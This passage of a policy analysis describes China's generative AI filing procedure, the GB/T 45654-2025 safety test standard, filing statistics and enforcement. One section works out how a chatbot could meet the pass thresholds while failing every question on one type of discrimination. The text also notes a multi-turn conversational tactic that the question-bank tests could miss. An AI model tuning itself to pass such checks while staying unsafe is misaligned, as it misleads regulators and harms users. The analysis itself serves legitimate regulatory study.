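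Liu would base the filing requirement on an algorithm's risk, its connection with the public interest, how explainable it is and how well the company already complies. Liu also wants strict review and approval in advance, with licences for some uses, such as making films with generative AI. This is hard to reconcile with Liu's argument against treating filing as a licence, which rests partly on the concern that a barrier to entry would hold back technology. Liu cites Articles 24 and 25 in support of advance review, but Article 24 gives companies ten days to file after a service starts, so the CAC would have to change the rule.

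Liu objects that companies largely choose what to publish, so the entries contain little that anyone can use. Liu proposes a list of protected matters, such as state secrets, trade secrets and private data, along with fuller disclosure for riskier algorithms and a channel for the public to report problems. These changes would help the Weibo user and the Meituan rider more than the present entries do. But Liu would also let companies use explainable algorithms they developed themselves without disclosing or filing them. Large platforms build many of their own recommenders, so this exemption could remove some of the most influential algorithms from the registry.

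## How generative AI services are tested and filed

Generative AI filing starts with documents, as algorithm filing does, but officials then test the product. The procedure is based on Article 17 of the 2023 interim measures, which does not describe the steps. The Guangzhou guide sets out two rounds of review, first by the provincial cyberspace office and then by the CAC.

### From application to number

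A company first contacts the provincial office and gets the filing form. It then assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts. It submits the form with a safety assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for staff who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It must also describe its training data, how the algorithm works and how it moderates content.

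Some of the test accounts must have the company's content filters on, and others must have them off. This lets officials see both what the model itself produces and roughly what a user would see. The guide gives no reason for requiring both kinds of account, but a large difference between their outputs would suggest that the company relies on filters to block unsafe output from its model.

The provincial office reviews the documents and runs technical safety tests. If the application fails, the office tells the company what to change, which may include the model as well as the paperwork, and the company applies again. If it passes, the office forwards it to the CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. The CAC then either issues a filing number or makes the company file again.

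Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Companies may have to start the filing process earlier than they expect. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan warn that a test version with enough users may already count as a service to the public. A product sold only to businesses may also count if those businesses use it to serve the public, for example as a customer-service bot.

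### Registration of applications

A company that registers an application built on someone else's filed model does not have to submit a safety assessment report. The Guangzhou guide otherwise lists the same materials for registration and filing, including the test accounts. Once an application is live, the company must display the model's name and the filing or registration number, as the CAC reminded providers in a notice of November 2026.

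Some companies do not realise that they have to do anything before launching an AI function. The law firm Jincheng Tongda (2026) notes in *企业AI备案了吗？* that businesses adding AI functions to customer service, marketing and training often give too little thought to whether they can launch as soon as they have connected to a model.

The lighter procedure makes sense if the application simply passes questions to a model that officials have already tested, but less sense if the developer has changed how the model behaves, for instance by instructing it to play a character. In September 2026 Xinhua carried the CAC's summary of an enforcement campaign, which criticised several platforms whose AI agents had pornographic material in their profiles and conversations. The CAC did not say whether the platforms had filed or registered.

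### The national standard

A national standard for these tests, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in effect since 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the full text as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard's stated uses include supporting filing, registration and testing. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, and its test methods are "for reference", so officials may well use other questions or stricter thresholds. Companies that have to file, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to draft it, alongside universities and state bodies.

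The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

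To test for these risks, a company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month.

| What the questions test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% safe in each check |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
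| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before filtering, which may be one reason officials want unfiltered accounts. The last question bank stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. It must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

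The standard also bars companies from using a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items of the training data, at least 96% must be acceptable.

### How many failures a passing model may have

A chatbot tested with the smallest permitted question banks and samples can pass even if 100 of the 1,000 answers checked by people contain one of the 31 risks. The software check allows another 100. The chatbot may also refuse 15 of the 300 questions it should answer, and answer 15 of the 300 it should refuse. The checks done by people therefore allow up to 115 unsafe answers in total.

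These failures may all be of a similar kind, because the standard sets no separate threshold for each risk. The main bank needs only 50 questions on each form of discrimination, so a random sample of half the bank would contain about 25. The chatbot could fail every sampled question on discrimination by gender, age, occupation and health, about 100 in all, and still score roughly 90%. The refusal test covers the same risks and would catch some of this, but it needs only 20 questions per risk, so a sample of 300 from the bank of 500 would contain about 12. A chatbot that answered all 12 questions on one risk and refused everything else would score 96%, one point above the threshold.

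A filed chatbot probably gives unsafe answers to fewer than one in ten ordinary questions, because the test questions are designed to provoke such answers, most users ask about other things, and filters remove some of the unsafe answers. But a service can have a filing number and still have a serious weakness in one area.

The tests also don't suit AI agents well. The 31 risks are about training data and generated content, but officials in 2026 worried that agents would take actions nobody had authorised. A test result also applies to only one version of a model. Under the standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after important updates, but CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures when companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. The CAC reported a change to only one service's filing in September and October 2026, when more than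 1,100 services were already on the list. Companies may have filed some new versions as new services, but it is very unlikely that so few models changed in two months.

### The filing batches

Companies had completed 302 generative AI filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. They completed another 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC now announces new filings every two months. Digital Policy Alert summarises the first two announcements for 2026. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) covered the next two, reporting that 988 services had completed filing by 30 June (*国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026) and another 124 in July and August (*国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026). The latest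 figures are from the CAC's November notice.

| Period | New filings | Total filings | New registrations | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2024 | 302 | 302 | 105 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
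| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

The two totals for April are sums of the earlier figures, and the CAC published all the others. The series adds up exactly, which confirms the latest total of 1,245. It also suggests that the CAC does not subtract closed services, since at least one has probably closed in almost two years. The total is therefore probably the number of services that have ever completed filing.

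Companies filed more services in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025. Registrations grew even faster and overtook new filings in the summer, as more developers built on models that others had filed.

The July–August batch includes seven services that run on mobile phones, which the CAC announced separately on 15 July. Zhang Gang's report for the state broadcaster, *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), names Apple Intelligence as one of them. The others, listed in Merits & Tree's July bulletin, came from Huawei, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi, Samsung and Nubia. A model on a phone can work offline, where filters on the company's servers can't reach it. The national standard therefore requires a keyword filter and safety logs on the device, with updates whenever the device goes online. By 9 November Apple had extended its filing to tablets and laptops, according to a headline alongside 第一财经's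 *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Officials mostly cite these totals as signs of progress. At a conference in August 2024, Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, said that more than 180 models were available to the public and had 564 million registered users, TechNode reported. In December 2025 the CAC listed over 700 filed products among China's technological breakthroughs of the past five years, alongside advances in chips and basic software, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). Local governments compete on the same figures. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) claims 30% of the national total for the capital. A city that boasts about its filings has a reason to help companies pass, and its one-on-one guidance may lead them to build safer models or just teach them what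 reviewers want to see.

### Filing or licence

Generative AI filing fits the description of ex ante governance much better than algorithm filing, which a company can complete after launch. Officials test the model and can make the company change it before they issue a filing number, which also makes the process look like licensing.

The CAC defends the procedure mainly through its choice of words. It calls the procedure "filing", presents it as support for innovation, and tells providers in its notices that they "can" complete it through their local office. Article 23 of the 2023 measures covers licences separately.

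Other descriptions are less careful. The Guangzhou guide calls the provincial office's decision 审批, the usual Chinese term for official examination and approval, and TechNode wrote that the models had "received approval". As early as 2023, Xie and Zhao described the security assessment as highly substantive, with checks on a company's staffing, data security and content review.

Generative AI filing comes close to what Wang Youhai calls a "licence-type filing", and for most consumer products it works as a licence. Officials examine the substance in advance, and a company that fails would struggle to offer a phone app, because the main Android stores ask for proof of filing. Huawei's store added a specific check for generative AI filings during the 2026 campaign, according to the CAC's July summary, which Xinhua also carried. This is less certain for a service that runs only on a website,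 because Article 17 doesn't expressly forbid launching before filing and officials would have to notice the service.

Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry-level rule such as the 2023 measures cannot create a licence, and an authority that refuses a licence must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. If a court treated generative AI filing as a licence, the CAC would need a higher-ranking legal basis for it, and rejected companies would gain rights that the Guangzhou guide does not mention.

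Chinese scholars want to resolve the mismatch in opposite ways. The 2025 article in the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China's journal proposes that officials only receive materials, check procedure, and tell companies clearly what is missing. Supervision would then come mostly after filing, through remote checks, random inspections with published results, and closer attention to companies with poor compliance records. Companies could also file on the basis of a written promise to comply. Liu Tianlong instead proposes strict advance review and licences for some uses. The article's proposal would make filing a procedural step again but give up most of the control before launch, while Liu's would keep that control and recognise it in law as licensing.

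### Enforcement and its results

In July 2023, an app-store operator removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps. Its explanation, which Xie and Zhao quote, cited the deep-synthesis provisions and a permit from the industry ministry. The removals show how a store can enforce Chinese rules, but they did not result from generative AI filing, because the measures on generative AI took effect two weeks later.

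The written penalties for failing to file are mild. Article 21 of the 2023 measures refers to the penalties in other laws. Where those do not apply, officials can issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

The CAC began a much larger campaign against misuse of AI in April 2026, with failure to file or register among its first targets. By early July it had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to its summary that month. That is almost nine times the number of services that had completed filing or registration by then. But the campaign's first phase also targeted weak content filters, unlabelled AI-generated material and the poisoning of training data. The CAC did not break the figure down, so it is unclear how many of the 14,000 had failed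 to file or register.

In the second phase officials turned to what people did with AI, such as faking disaster scenes or impersonating celebrities. According to the CAC's September summary, they had by then dealt with over 2,400 more websites and apps and 49,000 accounts. The CAC publicised seven kinds of case, none of which was a failure to file. The most relevant concerned the agents with pornographic content. The CAC said that operators who refused to correct such problems would face warnings, fines, removal or closure.

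Companies that had already filed were still adding safeguards during the campaign. Zhipu, whose chatbot was in the first group cleared for public release in 2023, built a system to catch users who reverse their apparent intention over several turns of a conversation. The standard's tests, which score answers to questions drawn from a bank, could easily miss that tactic. This suggests that neither companies nor officials consider the work on a model finished once it is filed.

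The numbers of filings and removals are weak evidence of harm prevented. Filings rise as the industry grows, and the CAC's notices do not include how many applicants failed or what they had to fix. An app removed for lacking a filing number may have been harmless, or may already have caused harm. Removals may also rise because there are more inspectors or more apps. It would be more useful to know how models scored when companies first applied and again after they made the required changes, and whether filed services later caused fewer incidents per user than comparable unfiled ones. The provincial offices should already have much of the data on test scores, because they retest models when companies reapply.
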